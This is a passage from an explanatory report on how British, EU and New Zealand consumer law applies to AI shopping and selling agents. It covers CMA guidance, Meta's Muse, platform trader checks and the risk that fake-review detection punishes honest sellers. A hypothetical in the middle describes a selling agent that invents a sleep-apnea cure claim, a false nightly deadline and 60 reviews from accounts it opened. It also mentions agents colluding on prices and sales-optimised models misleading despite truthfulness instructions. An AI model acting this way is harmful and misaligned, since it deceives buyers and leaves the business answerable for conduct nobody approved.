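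The CMA does not say how much the person checking has to read. A seller with 10,000 pages would need 500 hours to spend three minutes on each, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Checking a sample is more realistic. If one page in a hundred contained a false claim, a random sample of 100 pages would include at least one of them about 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. Reading 300 pages would take 15 hours. Finding a false claim would show the seller that there is a problem, but most of the false pages would stay online until somebody looked for the rest.

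The CMA suggests A/B testing, among other methods, in which a business tries two versions and compares the results. If the business compares only sales, it repeats the conditions of El and Zou's experiment, so it would also have to score each version for accuracy. Rewriting the agent's instructions may not be enough to keep it truthful, since El and Zou's models already had instructions to be truthful.

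Lawyers who have commented on the guidance agree that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does. A contract that shifts the risk to the agent's supplier does not protect the business from regulators (SCL's *When AI Acts*). British regulators have said in a joint paper that they will not accept "my agent did it" as a defense (summarized in Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*). How contract law treats an AI agent's promises is less settled, because software has no legal personality and may not be an "agent" in the legal sense (Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*).

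### Meta's Muse

The March guidance covers agents that businesses use on their customers. On 24 November 2026 the CMA turned to agents that work for customers, because Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain that day. Amazon had blocked Muse from its store in September.

The CMA (2026) said that a company offering such an agent must explain the agent's risks and limits when people sign up, and again when they need the information to make a decision. Users must be able to see what will happen if they give the agent more access or freedom, and to change these permissions easily. The terms and conditions must match the advertising and must not surprise users about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

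The CMA was in contact with Meta for several weeks before the launch, and as a result Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not say which terms changed, so outsiders would have to compare the old and new versions to judge how much the talks achieved. The talks continue, and the CMA says it will look closely at how Muse works in practice. It has also set up an online form for reporting problems with Muse and other agents.

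Acting before a launch is far quicker than a five-year investigation. The terms matter for shopping because they could help decide, for example, whether the user or Meta bears the loss if Muse pays a cloned shop for shoes that never arrive. The CMA would learn of such a problem only if people reported it or its own checks found it. CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the way British consumer law applies to these agents "uncertain and untested".

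The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) announced a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. In November, the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies that sell these agents.

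### Who would answer for a dishonest selling agent

A hypothetical case shows where the British rules are strong and where they are weak. A seller in Leeds buys a selling agent from a software company and tells it to increase sales of a £30 pillow on a marketplace. The agent writes that the pillow treats sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It also advertises an offer as ending that night, then repeats the claim every night, and posts 60 five-star reviews from accounts it has opened. By the time a customer complains, the agent has sold 4,000 pillows and the seller has still not read the listing.

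The seller deployed the agent and is the easiest party to hold responsible. The Act's list of banned practices includes falsely claiming that a product can treat disease and submitting fake reviews. Neither ban depends on what the seller knew, and the CMA treats the agent's actions like an employee's. The CMA could fine the seller and order compensation. If the seller made £10 on each pillow, refunding all 4,000 customers would cost £120,000, which is three times the profit and much more than an hour spent reading the page would have cost.

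The nightly deadline is a slightly harder case. The Act bans it when the purpose is to make buyers decide at once, but the seller may never have thought about deadlines. An employee who invented one would usually have that purpose, and the CMA would probably argue that an agent instructed to sell more has it too. There seems to be no British decision on this point.

For the agent's maker, the fake reviews matter more than the pillow's medical claim. The Act bans offering sellers a service that makes it easier to submit fake reviews, but its list of banned practices has no similar ban on helping others write false product pages. A maker that advertised its agent as a way to raise ratings with generated reviews would likely breach this ban, since the CMA gives a similar promise by a search-optimization firm as an example of a breach.

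A general-purpose agent is a harder case. One of the CMA's examples of making fake reviews easier is an online platform that knowingly allows their sale on its site. If the CMA applied the same standard to software, it would need evidence that the maker knew what the agent was doing. The American complaint against Rytr lacked such evidence. The seller might be able to recover money from the maker under their contract.

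The marketplace has a clear duty about the reviews. Sixty five-star reviews from new accounts in a short time is the kind of pattern the CMA tells publishers to look for. If the marketplace had reasonable checks and the reviews still got through, it may have met its duty. If it had no checks, or left the reviews up after a complaint, the CMA could fine it even if the marketplace knew nothing about the agent. The Act has no equally specific duty for product pages that sellers upload, so the CMA would have to rely on the Act's general rules, such as the standard of care required of traders.

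A seller who uses a false name and an address that does not exist breaks the same rules, but the CMA has no one to fine. Buyers may get their money back through their banks, and the marketplace can remove the page, though the seller can open another. The agent's maker may be the best source of information about the seller's identity, because somebody paid for the agent, perhaps with a card in their own name.

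### Checking sellers before they start

To prevent this, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a marketplace to collect each trader's name, address, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any trade register number before the trader can sell. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that these are reliable, and must suspend a trader who does not correct false details. An agent can easily make up a name, but would find it harder to obtain a matching bank account. A check that only collects documents would be weaker, since Visa expects agents to forge them.

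These duties apply to marketplaces and may not cover a store builder such as Shopify. Enforcement also takes time. The European Commission opened a case against the marketplace Temu in October 2024, partly over whether it kept suspended rogue traders from returning. In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal goods. In February 2026 it opened formal proceedings against Shein, also partly over illegal goods. None of these steps was a final ruling, and both cases concern how a platform manages risk across millions of listings, so they do little to settle who would pay for the pillows.

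New Zealand's approach is closer to Britain's. On 18 November 2026 its Commerce Commission published guidance that makes businesses responsible for AI-written product descriptions, reviews and chatbot answers, including those from bought-in tools, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). The guidance covers ghost stores that use AI-made content to look like real local retailers. The Commission also warns that cartel law applies when software sets prices, so the law would cover agreements like those between the agents in Vending-Bench Arena.

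New Zealand's Commerce Commission tells businesses to review AI-generated content before publishing it, while Britain's CMA asks them to regularly review what the agent is doing. Reviewing the pillow's listing before publication would have caught its medical claim before anyone saw it, but a business that checked every page this way would lose much of the benefit of an agent that writes pages by itself.

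New Zealand courts can fine a business up to NZ$600,000 for each breach of the law against misleading customers. In August a court ordered the owner of The TV Shop to pay NZ$1.1 million for conduct that included undisclosed reviews by staff. For a large company, a British fine based on turnover could be many times higher.

### The burden on honest small sellers

Platforms that have to prevent fake reviews may protect themselves by punishing sellers on weak evidence. In *Fake reviews*, Travers Smith expects some businesses to argue that a platform wrongly penalized them and seriously harmed them. Small sellers are more vulnerable than large ones, because a suspension may close their only shop and they may not have a lawyer or a contact at the platform.

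Suppose that 500 of a marketplace's 10,000 sellers buy reviews, and that its detection system catches 80% of those sellers but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would suspend 400 dishonest sellers and 95 honest ones, so nearly one in five suspended sellers would be honest. A dishonest seller could add to that number by buying obviously fake reviews for an honest rival.

When the CMA consulted on its guidance, the Coalition for Trusted Reviews, which represents some review platforms, welcomed the CMA's acceptance that no single approach suits every site. It also asked for flexibility in interpreting the duties.

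The CMA says the duties increase with the risk. A shop that publishes only its own customers' reviews can check them against its orders, so it needs to do less than a marketplace with millions of reviewers. Cripps' *Fake reviews* interprets the guidance in the same way. But a small business can't use a lack of money or staff as an excuse for doing nothing. The CMA also tells publishers to avoid removing genuine reviews, and suggests harsher penalties for repeat offences.

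That last suggestion would help the 95 honest sellers most. If the marketplace first left the suspicious reviews out of the rating, a wrongly flagged seller might drop from 4.6 stars to 4.4 for a week while somebody investigated. An immediate ban would cost the same seller a week's income or more. A quick appeal to a person who can look at the seller's orders would reduce the harm further, and a large marketplace could afford it.

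Weak rules also hurt honest sellers. Gandhi and colleagues found that fake reviews on Amazon moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, and a new seller with ten real reviews competes with one who has bought fifty. The EU exempts small platforms from its trader checks, which avoids part of the burden but lets fraudsters move to those platforms. Their listings would reach fewer buyers there, at least until the platforms grew.
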